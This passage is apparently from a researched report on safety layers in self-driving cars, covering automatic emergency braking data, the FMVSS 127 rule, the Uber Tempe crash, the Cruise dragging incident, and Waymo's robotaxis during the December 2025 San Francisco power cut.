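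Switching to the rule-based planner when the learned planner has low confidence can miss confident mistakes and reject safe plans, so Janssen and colleagues measured the risk of each planned path instead. Checking the path can catch a confident mistake, but only if the car has detected the danger. A confidence check might help when the car has missed something but the scene looks unfamiliar, so using both checks could be more useful than using either alone.

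Measuring the backup's effect would take the same kind of simulation as measuring the effect of Tesla's emergency brake. NVIDIA would also need to examine crashes and near misses in which the evaluator didn't switch to the backup, because a count of successful rescues would leave out the dangers the evaluator missed.

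## Automatic emergency braking and the Uber crash of 2018

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is the most widely used rule layer, and it has a much longer record on public roads than any backup planner. In 2016, 20 carmakers pledged to fit it to at least 95% of their new cars, SUVs, pickups and vans in the United States. *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, reports that they have now met the last target, which covered vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds. The required braking performance was low. A system could qualify by slowing the car by 10 miles per hour in a single test at 25 miles per hour, though many current systems do far better.

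### Time to collision

A basic automatic emergency braking system calculates the time to collision, which is the gap to the object ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car travelling at 20 metres per second (45 miles per hour) towards a stationary lorry 60 metres away has a time to collision of 3 seconds. The system warns the driver when this time falls below one threshold and brakes when it falls below a lower one.

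The lower threshold determines whether the car stops in time. At its present speed *v*, a car would cover its stopping distance of *v*²/(2*b*) in *v*/(2*b*) seconds, where *b* is the braking rate. If the car in the example can brake at 8 metres per second squared, it needs 25 metres, so the system can wait until the time to collision is 1.25 seconds. If it waits longer, the car hits the lorry:

| Time to collision when braking starts | Distance left | Speed at impact |
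|---|---|---|
| 1.25 s | 25 m | 0 |
| 1.0 s | 20 m | 20 mph |
| 0.8 s | 16 m | 27 mph |
| 0.5 s | 10 m | 35 mph |

Late braking still helps. Braking that starts at 0.8 seconds removes almost two-thirds of the car's kinetic energy before the impact.

Designers make these systems wait because a driver approaching an obstacle is usually about to brake or steer. Moving two metres sideways and straightening out takes about 1.3 seconds at a sideways acceleration of 5 metres per second squared, whatever the car's speed. The time needed for braking grows with speed, from 1.25 seconds in the example to almost 1.9 at 30 metres per second (67 miles per hour). A system that always braked early enough to stop from that speed would also brake for drivers who still had time to steer around the obstacle. Braking later avoids many of these false interventions, but only reduces the severity of some crashes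 that earlier braking could have prevented.

A designer can instead define the threshold as a braking rate. To stop within a distance *d*, the car must brake at *v*²/(2*d*). In the example, this is 3.3 metres per second squared at 60 metres, 5 at 40 metres and 8 at 25 metres. The system acts when the required rate comes close to the maximum the brakes can deliver.

Either threshold is far more permissive than RSS. If one car follows another at a distance of 10 metres, with both travelling at 20 metres per second, RSS counts the gap as much too small. A braking system triggered only by time to collision does nothing, because the gap isn't closing. It reacts only once the front car slows down, when it may be too late to avoid a collision.

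### What the crash records show

The largest body of evidence comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers share data with NHTSA. Its *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) used vehicle identification numbers to match nine manufacturers' equipment records for 98 million vehicles of model years 2015 to 2023 with police reports of 21.2 million crashes in 16 states. The reports included 7.7 million of these vehicles, 2.1 million of them in the types of crash the study covered.

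The analysts didn't know how far each car had travelled, so they couldn't calculate crashes per mile. Instead, they compared how often cars ran into the vehicle ahead with how often they were hit from behind. Emergency braking should reduce the first kind of crash, while the second roughly reflects how much a car is on the road. For example, if cars without emergency braking hit the vehicle ahead 800 times for every 1,000 times they are hit from behind, and cars with it do so 400 times, the estimated reduction is 50%. The analysts also adjusted for differences such as the driver's age, alcohol, weather and speed limit.

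The table gives the reductions for cars with emergency braking, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The last column covers crashes in which a single car with pedestrian detection hit a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user.

| Severity of the crash | Running into the vehicle ahead | Hitting a pedestrian or cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| All crashes | 49.1% (48.5–49.7) | 8.5% (3.6–13.2), injury crashes only |
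| Moderate injury or worse | 55.3% (53.8–56.8) | 7.9% (2.1–13.3) |
| Serious injury or death | 41.8% (36.2–46.9) | 10.0% (1.5–17.8) |

Halving rear-end crashes is a large effect for a simple layer. The reduction has grown from 45.5% in cars of model years 2015 to 2017 to 51.6% in those of 2021 to 2023. The effect is smaller for the worst crashes. PARTS suggests that many of these involve very high speeds or impaired drivers, which the systems weren't designed to handle. There were too few fatal crashes to reliably estimate the effect on deaths alone. Automatic braking also helped less in bad weather and on poor road surfaces.

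This method could make harm from false braking look like a benefit. If emergency brakes sometimes stop cars for no reason, other vehicles will hit those cars from behind more often. Those crashes would raise the count that is supposed to reflect time on the road. In the example above, 100 extra crashes of this kind would raise the estimated reduction from 50% to 55%. PARTS cites earlier work with mileage data that supports its choice of comparison, so the distortion is probably small.

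An IIHS study avoids the problem by counting crashes per registered vehicle. It found 43% fewer rear-end crashes for pickups with emergency braking, based on police reports from 25 states between 2017 and 2020, according to F&I Magazine's *Automatic Brakes Cut Crashes, Studies Say*. Two different methods gave similar answers, so there is little doubt that emergency braking prevents a large share of rear-end crashes by human drivers.

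The evidence on pedestrians is weaker. MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* summarises an earlier PARTS analysis of the same fleet, the partnership's first to find a statistically significant benefit for pedestrians (9%). PARTS found no difference between day and night for pedestrian crashes, but the sample may have been too small to reveal one.

Track tests give more reason for concern about darkness. NHTSA's preliminary tests of 2025 models found that current systems don't consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. IIHS has added night-time runs to its pedestrian test, which should push manufacturers to improve, but test results don't measure how often cars crash on the road. The 8.5% average could combine a good result by day with a poor one at night.

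All these figures are for cars built with automatic emergency braking, but some owners may have switched it off. If so, the figures understate how much the system helps when it is on. PARTS also can't separate injuries the system prevented by avoiding a crash from those it prevented by making a crash less severe.

### False braking and the American rule

Much less is known about how often emergency brakes stop a car unnecessarily. In 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation into unexpected deceleration in Teslas. It closed the case in July 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). That is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show how often false emergency braking happens, because other functions, such as cruise control, can also slow a car unexpectedly.

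False braking is also part of the dispute over an American rule that would make better brakes compulsory. NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 in May 2024. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, set out its main demands for new cars and light trucks:

- avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 miles per hour;
- brake automatically at up to 90 miles per hour when a collision with a vehicle is imminent, and at up to 45 for a pedestrian;
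- detect pedestrians in darkness as well as daylight.

NHTSA estimated that the rule would prevent over 24,000 injuries and at least 360 deaths a year. Carmakers asked the agency to reconsider. When it left the rule largely unchanged, the head of their trade association said the rule would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers". The association went to court in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since that February.

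Arithmetic gives the carmakers' complaint some support. To stop for a stationary vehicle from 62 miles per hour, a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared must start braking about 1.7 seconds before it would hit the vehicle. For almost half a second after that, the driver could still swerve in time to avoid it. The higher the speed from which a rule requires a full stop, the more often the car has to brake before anyone can tell whether the driver was about to swerve. Better sensors don't remove this uncertainty, because it concerns the driver's intentions.

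On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for large manufacturers to comply from September 2029 to September 2031. The 2029 deadline applies unless the agency adopts the change. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* quotes the agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, as saying that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". The agency is also asking for data on false braking and its dangers.

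The safety group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety opposes the delay. It finds the proposal confounding because the government is speeding up the approval of automated vehicles that use automatic braking, according to a statement quoted in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026).

### From human drivers to learned ones

An emergency brake might help a learned driver much less than it helps a person. It prevents many rear-end crashes that happen because people look away, follow too closely or react late. A learned driver doesn't get distracted and is more likely to fail by missing an unfamiliar object or planning badly around it, as in the Fail2Drive tests. An emergency brake that shares its detection software may miss the object too.

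Part of the measured benefit also comes from the driver. Every car with emergency braking in the PARTS data had a forward collision warning too, so some drivers presumably braked at the warning, before automatic braking was needed. A car without a driver would lose that part of the benefit.

An ordinary emergency braking system waits because it cannot predict what the driver will do next. An automated car plans its trajectory, so an emergency braking system with access to that plan could check whether the car is about to steer clear. If not, it could brake earlier without adding many false interventions. This requires a reliable connection between the braking and driving systems, which Uber's test vehicles lacked in 2018.

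### Elaine Herzberg's path across the road

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system and sensors. It was travelling at about 44 miles per hour under automated control, with one operator in the driver's seat. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs what the software did.

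The sensors worked. Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the software tracked her from then on, but it never classified her as a pedestrian:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the Volvo's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
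| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the Volvo's left |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the Volvo's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the Volvo's lane |

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and the goal assigned to its class. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the previous positions. A single position gives no speed or direction, so the prediction then depended on the assigned goal. The software assumed that vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane would follow the lane, and it treated unknown objects, which had no goal, as stationary. Herzberg was walking across the road, but the software predicted that she would stand still or move along it.

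Her earlier positions showed that she was heading for the Volvo's lane, since someone walking at 1.4 metres per second covers nearly 8 metres in 5.6 seconds. Software that kept those positions could have predicted the crossing without knowing whether she was a pedestrian, a cyclist or something else. Even a correct classification might not have been enough, because Uber's software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could predict that they would cross only after classifying them as pedestrians for long enough to measure their movement.

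The emergency would have been avoidable if the software had predicted Herzberg's path early. At 5.6 seconds before impact, the Volvo was about 110 metres away and could have stopped by braking at 1.8 metres per second squared, which passengers would barely notice. At 2.5 seconds, it would have needed to brake at about 4 metres per second squared, which is firm but well within the car's limits. Instead, at 1.5 seconds, the software planned to steer right around Herzberg, treating her as a stationary object. She kept walking to the right, and 0.3 seconds later the plan no longer worked.

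Uber's system was modular, so this crash doesn't show an end-to-end policy failing in an unfamiliar situation. Its designers explicitly chose to discard an object's history and to ignore people crossing outside a crosswalk. A single learned network might have no labels to reset, but it can fail to respond to people for other reasons, as SimLingo did when it ran into most of the pedestrians walking along the road ahead.

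After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when its classification changes. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told investigators the new version would have identified Herzberg correctly and started controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the impact. This is plausible because the radar detected her early, but it is much easier to correct software for a crash that has already happened than to prepare it for a different unusual situation.

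### One second without braking

Uber's software also had a rule for emergencies that made the outcome worse. It defined an emergency as any situation where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or changing the braking by more than 5 metres per second squared each second. In an emergency, the software suppressed hard braking for one second while it verified the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could also take over during that second, but the software gave no alert when it began.

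Uber told the NTSB that it had added this delay because of false alarms, which could have caused needless violent manoeuvres. The worry had some basis, since other vehicles ran into the back of Uber's automated test vehicles 25 times between September 2016 and March 2018. It is unclear whether needless braking caused any of those crashes, but sudden stops would have added to the risk.

If the danger remained after the second had passed, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if that would prevent the collision. If it wouldn't, the software sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually, without trying to reduce the force of the crash.

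In Tempe, the suppression began 1.2 seconds before the impact, when the Volvo was traveling at 43 miles per hour, and ended 0.2 seconds before it. By then the software could no longer prevent the collision within its limits, so it sounded the alarm and planned a gentle slowdown. The Volvo was already slowing slightly for a planned turn, and it hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

The Volvo was about 22.5 metres away when the suppression began. If it had braked at 7 metres per second squared from that moment instead of delaying, it would have hit her at about 17 miles per hour. The police estimated that the vehicle could brake at 0.92 *g* on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres. Both calculations are rough and ignore the time brakes take to build up force.

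But removing the delay alone would not have achieved either result. Uber also limited how fast the braking could increase, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared. With that limit, immediate braking would probably still have led to an impact at a little over 30 miles per hour. To make a real difference so late, Uber would have had to drop the delay, relax the limit and allow hard braking when a crash was unavoidable.

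An ordinary automatic emergency braking system also delays braking, but then it brakes hard. Uber's rule avoided false interventions but also prevented correct ones when they were most urgent, and Uber relied on the operator to compensate. The NTSB found that ruling out emergency braking for unavoidable crashes had increased the risk of testing on public roads. Uber later changed the software to brake as hard as possible in those cases too.

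### Volvo's own brake

The Volvo had a factory-installed automatic emergency braking system called City Safety, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. It worked when a person drove the vehicle, but City Safety and its collision warning switched off automatically whenever Uber's system took control.

Volvo and Uber gave two technical reasons for disabling City Safety. Uber's radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's, so each system could misread the other's signals. The brake controller also had no way to decide which command to follow if Uber's software and City Safety sent conflicting ones. These are real problems because radar interference could make the car brake for nothing or miss an obstacle, and a safety layer without authority over the brakes may not be able to act, as *AutoAgent0* showed in simulation with animals on the road. Uber could have replaced the missing functions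 in its own software, but its emergency rule did less than City Safety. The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of safety without fully replacing it.

Volvo later simulated what City Safety would have done. Its engineers used the car's recorded position and speed and created 20 versions of Herzberg's movement, with slightly different walking speeds and angles. The warning sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the brakes came on at 1.4 seconds. Even if the operator did not react, the car avoided her in 17 of the 20 versions because it slowed enough for her to walk out of its way. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 miles per hour.

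This is good evidence that the brake could have saved her life, but it doesn't show an 85% chance that it would have. The 20 versions are variations on one event, and the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. In the simulation, the system detected Herzberg at 50 metres, about 2.5 seconds away. In the test vehicle's forward-camera recordings, she becomes visible only about 2 seconds before the impact. But investigators who visited the road at night could see much farther than the dashboard video suggested, and Volvo's camera may have done better as well. The car's speed was also close to 43 miles per hour, the upper limit of the system's stated range for pedestrians.

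The PARTS results are another reason for caution, since cars with pedestrian braking had only about 9% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and cyclists. Many of those crashes were probably harder to prevent by braking than the one in Tempe, for example because somebody stepped out from behind a parked car. But the difference between 9% on the road and 17 out of 20 in simulation is too large to assume that City Safety would have performed as well in the dark as its sensors did in the model.

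After the crash, Uber made Volvo's warning and emergency brake available during automated driving. Engineers could therefore resolve the conflict between Volvo's system and Uber's, but Uber had been testing on public roads before they had done so.

### The operator and the company

The NTSB named the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her personal phone, not the lack of automatic emergency braking. She was streaming a television show on the phone. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the centre console. She looked down 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked only after it. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least reduce the force of the impact.

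Long stretches without incident make this kind of inattention likely. The operator had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. People monitor a system less carefully the more reliable it seems, which investigators call automation complacency. Uber still relied on the operator as the main protection in an emergency, and its system alerted her only 0.2 seconds before the impact, which is less time than anyone needs to react.

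Streetsblog SF's *Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (2019) reports that Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one about five months before the crash, and that its Arizona programme had no formal safety plan or dedicated safety staff. Managers could have used footage from cameras inside the cars to check whether operators were watching the road, but they rarely did. The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing causes, along with Herzberg's decision to cross away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated testing.

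Each of these failures made the car more dependent on its remaining protections. Uber relied on an operator to watch the road when it switched off Volvo's automatic braking and suppressed its own, but it had removed the second operator from each car and seldom checked on the one who remained. After the crash, it put two people back in each car and began to monitor their attention in real time.

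## When the safety manoeuvre causes harm: Cruise in 2023 and Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

Unlike Uber's test car, a driverless taxi has no operator to take over when something goes wrong, so its software has to stop the car with a minimal-risk manoeuvre. In San Francisco, such a manoeuvre injured a pedestrian in 2023, and a similar precaution blocked an ambulance in 2025.

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, began running driverless taxis in San Francisco in 2021. Its software monitored each car for faults. If a fault might affect the driving, the car pulled over. If the main driving system partly failed, the car slowed gradually to a stop and avoided places such as junctions. If the system failed completely, the car stopped quickly in its lane. After a collision, a separate set of rules determined whether the car pulled over or stayed put.

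These rules assume that a stopped car is safer than a moving one, and that the roadside is safer than a traffic lane. That is usually right, because a stationary car can't drive into anyone and other traffic is less likely to hit a car at the kerb. But the path to the stopping place has to be clear, and the stopped car mustn't block anyone. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that a "minimal risk condition" need not have the lowest possible risk. SAE's standard requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash.

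### The crash at Fifth and Market

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a woman started to cross on the far side of the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She walked through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the robotaxi's path, and the Nissan's driver fled.

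Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to work out what its car had done. It released the analysis along with a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on Cruise's dealings with regulators (Cruise, 2024). The table combines Exponent's reconstruction with speeds that Koopman read from its graphs.

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian steps into the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
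| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane | About 15 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 6.6 metres ahead | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over with her underneath | Up to 7.7 mph |
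| 8.8 | It stops again, about 6 metres farther on | 0 |

Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have stopped in time if it had begun to brake just as the pedestrian landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact. It began braking about half a second later, after covering two-thirds of the remaining distance.

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, but its figures leave some doubt. The Nissan struck her 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did, so a driver who saw that collision would have had about 2.1 seconds to start braking in time. Exponent assumes that drivers at night take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to a hazard they don't expect, and 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond to one they do. A driver already worried about a person standing in the next lane would therefore have had time to stop.

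The robotaxi's software was tracking the pedestrian and the Nissan, and their predicted paths were consistent with a collision almost two seconds before it happened. But the software checked only whether either of them would cross the robotaxi's own path, not whether they might hit each other.

Koopman also criticises the robotaxi for accelerating by 8 miles per hour in the 2.6 seconds that the pedestrian spent in its lane, which it did because a learned model predicted that she would be gone before the car arrived. California law requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or do whatever else is needed to protect the pedestrian. A simple rule against speeding up while somebody is crossing the car's lane would have left the robotaxi slower, and more than 4 metres farther back, when she left the lane. NHTSA also identified two public reports of Cruise cars encroaching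 on pedestrians in crosswalks.

### Why the car moved again

Cruise's collision software chose a response based on what the car had hit and where on the car the impact occurred. It treated anything other than a vehicle or large object as a person, so the pedestrian still counted as one even though the software had stopped recognising her. Uber's software had no such precaution in 2018, and it discarded Elaine Herzberg's tracking history each time it reclassified her.

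However, Cruise's software got the pedestrian's position wrong. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors it relied on could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but the rule for a side impact was to stop in the outermost lane.

The robotaxi was already in that lane. It moved again 0.05 seconds after stopping because Cruise's map had the edge of the lane in the wrong place, which led the software to reject the car's position and drive on to find a better one. Remote assistants connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over by then.

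The car dragged the pedestrian about 6 metres. One wheel was spinning against her leg, and according to Luu's notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, a monitor for mechanical faults mistook the difference in wheel speeds for a failed sensor and stopped the car. This mistake limited her injuries, because the car could otherwise have continued for up to 30 metres while looking for a place to stop. Her legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not track them.

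Exponent was working for Cruise, and the published version of its analysis leaves out many details of the software. Koopman advises readers to assume the analysis presents the company as favourably as possible. The timings are still fairly reliable because they come from the car's recordings. Several of the findings also count against Cruise. For example, Exponent accepts that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would have investigated before driving on.

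### What the recall changed

A month after the crash, Cruise recalled the collision software in all 950 of its driverless systems. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) states that with the updated software, the car would have stayed in place on 2 October, but doesn't explain how. Cruise may have improved how the software locates an impact, changed how it responds to a side impact, or both. Only a change to the response would protect people if the software got the location wrong again.

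Cruise estimated that its old software would have a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its fleet had driven just over 5 million miles. At those rates, the fleet had a 5% to 39% chance of at least one such collision, so a few million miles of testing could easily have missed the fault. In 270 million miles, about the distance Waymo's cars have driven without a driver, the old software would have had between 3 and 27 of these collisions.

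Cruise's early accounts of the crash left out the dragging. The company told reporters that the car had stopped immediately after the impact, and kept saying so after senior staff knew otherwise. Its first two written reports to NHTSA did not mention the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, partly because it believed the company had withheld this information. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise intended to mislead, but found that staff had not pointed out the dragging and had relied on a video that often failed to play properly. Companies' crash reports may therefore be an incomplete basis for assessing a safety rule, since Cruise's first reports covered the collision but omitted the harm that the rule had caused.

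### Staying still after a collision

Cruise's pull-over rule was reasonable for the side collision that its software had recorded, because moving out of traffic is usually sensible after another car scrapes a robotaxi. But that record was wrong, and nothing checked for a trapped person before the car moved.

Koopman proposes that after a collision, a car should not move until its software has located every nearby pedestrian, including anyone who might be underneath. The software in the Cruise crash could have applied a simple version of this rule. It had been tracking a person a few metres away and lost her just before the car hit something, which should have been enough to keep the car still.

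A more cautious rule would be to stay still after any contact. Its main advantage is that the software only has to detect a collision, without working out what the car hit or on which side. Cruise's car did detect the collision, so this rule would have prevented the dragging. Staying still would also have added little risk on that street, where the speed limit was 25 miles per hour. A driver approaching from behind at that speed needs about 26 metres to stop, assuming a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 7 metres per second squared.

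On a motorway, the same driver would need about 110 metres to stop from 67 miles per hour, so a car that stays stopped in its lane after a minor scrape could cause a much worse crash. Staying still could also be dangerous on a railway crossing or beside a fire. And if the software mistakes a pothole for a collision, the car will block traffic for no reason.

The rule also needs a condition for when the car may drive again. On 8 May 2025, a person on an electric scooter hit an empty robotaxi belonging to Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company, and fell beside it. Carrier Management (2025) reports that the robotaxi began to move, then stopped without touching the rider again. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) explains that its software could, in rare cases, lose track of a person lying right next to a stationary or very slow car and resume driving. A rule triggered by contact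 would not apply if a person lay down or fell there without touching the car.

Koopman also proposes that, after a collision, the car wait briefly for remote assistance before moving. This is probably the best default on city streets. The software may fail to track a person's legs beside a wheel, and someone looking through the cameras may notice them. Blocking traffic for a few minutes is better than risking a repeat of what happened in 2023. The software could make exceptions where staying put is immediately dangerous, but it would have to recognise those places correctly. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have chosen to move its cars quickly because it had been criticised when they blocked traffic.

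Having a self-driving car wait for a person's response works only if someone responds promptly. During the power cut in December 2025, Waymo's cars waited at junctions across San Francisco, and too many needed a response at once for people to answer them all promptly.

### The power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation contributed to a power cut across nearly a third of San Francisco, which left traffic lights dark over a large area. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Sometimes a car first sends a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed.

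This procedure had worked in smaller power cuts, and Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. The first lights failed around noon, and the cars had no notable problems for several hours. At about 3 pm, Waymo began to return cars to the depot because of power cuts at its own facilities. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose well above their usual level and the answers slowed down. Some cars waited at junctions for answers. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or recall them.

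Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of a stop in which the car cannot proceed without help. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and somebody had to retrieve it in the rest, up to 64 cases. Waymo cautions that the total includes stops caused by ordinary congestion and other drivers, so it overstates the number caused by dark traffic lights.

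The city's evidence covers fewer incidents but describes their effects. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A fifth of them mentioned emergency services. Seven involved Waymo cars blocking public transport, and one of these delayed a vehicle by 41 minutes. Three directly affected the fire department:

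- At 2:20 pm, firefighters arriving at the burning substation found a Waymo car in the way and had to move it to make room for other crews.
- A stopped Waymo car blocked an ambulance that had been sent out at 5:14 pm. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
- After 5:32 pm, another Waymo car blocked a fire crew on its way to a building fire. A dispatcher called Waymo's emergency line at 5:43 pm and was still on hold ten minutes later.

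The first of these blockages happened well before the backlog that Waymo described, so slow confirmations can't explain them all. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's line 31 times between about 3 pm and 8 pm and spent over two and a half hours on these calls, most of it on hold. The mayor eventually called Waymo's chief executive to ask the company to take its cars off the streets, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

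In January, Waymo told the regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). That is consistent with the fire department's three cases, but the city believes its records missed others because staff were busy with the emergency. SFMTA also acknowledges that the effects of the robotaxis are difficult to separate from those of the power cut.

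### Why many safe stops can block a city

Stopping to wait for confirmation is a cautious choice for a single car at a dark junction. The delay is short because an assistant is usually free, and other drivers can often get around the car. Both depend on few other cars needing help at the same time.

In a hypothetical example, a company has 20 remote assistants and each request takes one minute, so they can answer 20 requests a minute. If 15 arrive each minute, most cars get an answer quickly. If 30 arrive, the queue grows by 10 cars every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next to join will wait 15 minutes. A service can therefore work normally for hours and then deteriorate quickly once demand exceeds its capacity.

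Cars normally need help at different times, for unrelated reasons. If each of 829 cars needed help 1% of the time, independently of the others, about eight would need it at any moment, and the number would almost never reach 30. In a power cut, hundreds of cars can have the same problem at once, so that calculation no longer holds. The safety calculation for two sensors also assumes independent failures, so it fails in the same way when snow degrades both.

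Stopped cars can also cause more stops. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing them may require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if the software and the remote assistants deal with each car separately.

Each blocked street also did more harm than usual, because more people needed help. Emergency dispatchers received about 40% more calls than on an average day, and calls to the fire department rose by 58%. Testing one car at one dark junction would reveal none of this, and even a perfect record at such junctions would be little evidence of how a fleet behaves when all the lights fail.

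Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the disruption looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. This is largely fair, since the cars followed their instructions and Waymo could have suspended the service before the backlog grew. But the instructions were also part of the problem. Waymo acknowledges that it introduced the confirmation checks during its early deployment and needed to adapt them to its present scale. A rule that was safe for a small fleet became less safe as the fleet grew.

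### Fewer requests and faster warnings

Waymo has since made two changes to address the backlog. A sudden rise in requests about dark traffic lights now triggers an internal alert, so staff can respond sooner. Waymo can also mark part of a city as having a power cut. Cars there should then send fewer requests, because dark lights are expected in that area.

Both changes address the cause Waymo identified, but the company has not published a test of how they would perform in another power cut of this size. Sending fewer requests to remote assistants also means fewer human checks on the software's decisions. Power often returns to one street before another, so some lights in a marked area may be working. If glare hides a red light, the software might mistake it for a dark one and let the car cross after a brief stop, while cross traffic has a green light. A remote assistant could catch that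 mistake, though some made errors themselves when Waymo's cars encountered school buses.

Neither change gets a stranded car out of the way. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised for the disruption. Its representatives agreed with officials that the company relied too heavily on emergency crews to move its cars, according to SFCTA, the county's transport authority. There had also been an earlier problem with the emergency line. SFMTA describes an emergency in June 2025 when dispatchers called Waymo five times without getting an effective response.

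San Francisco wants regulators to require each company to have an emergency plan that matches the size of its fleet and to test it in exercises with the city. Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should require proof that robotaxis will respond properly to an earthquake.

An earthquake could be much harder to handle than the power cut because it might also disable the mobile network. Shorter queues wouldn't help if a car's request never reached an assistant. The car would need a rule for when it gets no answer, such as pulling over to the kerb after a set time so that fire engines and ambulances can pass. Its software would first have to make sure that nobody was lying beside or under the car, which Cruise's software failed to do in 2023.

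## Waymo's validation layer, and the school buses, floods and closed roads

During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's cars relied on remote workers to confirm some of their decisions. Each car also has an automatic check, which Waymo calls a validation layer. It examines every trajectory the driving software proposes and is meant to stop the car from following a dangerous or illegal one. Even so, Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses, into flood water and into closed freeway lanes between September 2025 and May 2026.

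### A learned planner with a separate check

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, published in December 2025, describes a design between the modular and end-to-end approaches. One part of the driving model combines camera, lidar and radar data and reacts quickly. A slower part, a vision-language model trained with Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. For example, if a vehicle ahead is on fire but the lanes are physically clear, it can prompt the car to turn around or take another route. A decoder uses the output of both parts to predict how other road users will move and to generate the car's trajectory.

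Waymo trains these parts together, so it can use planning errors to improve perception, an advantage Tesla claims for its single network. But Waymo's model also produces a list of objects and a description of the road layout. Another program can check a trajectory against these, which would be much harder if the model's parts exchanged only unlabelled numbers.

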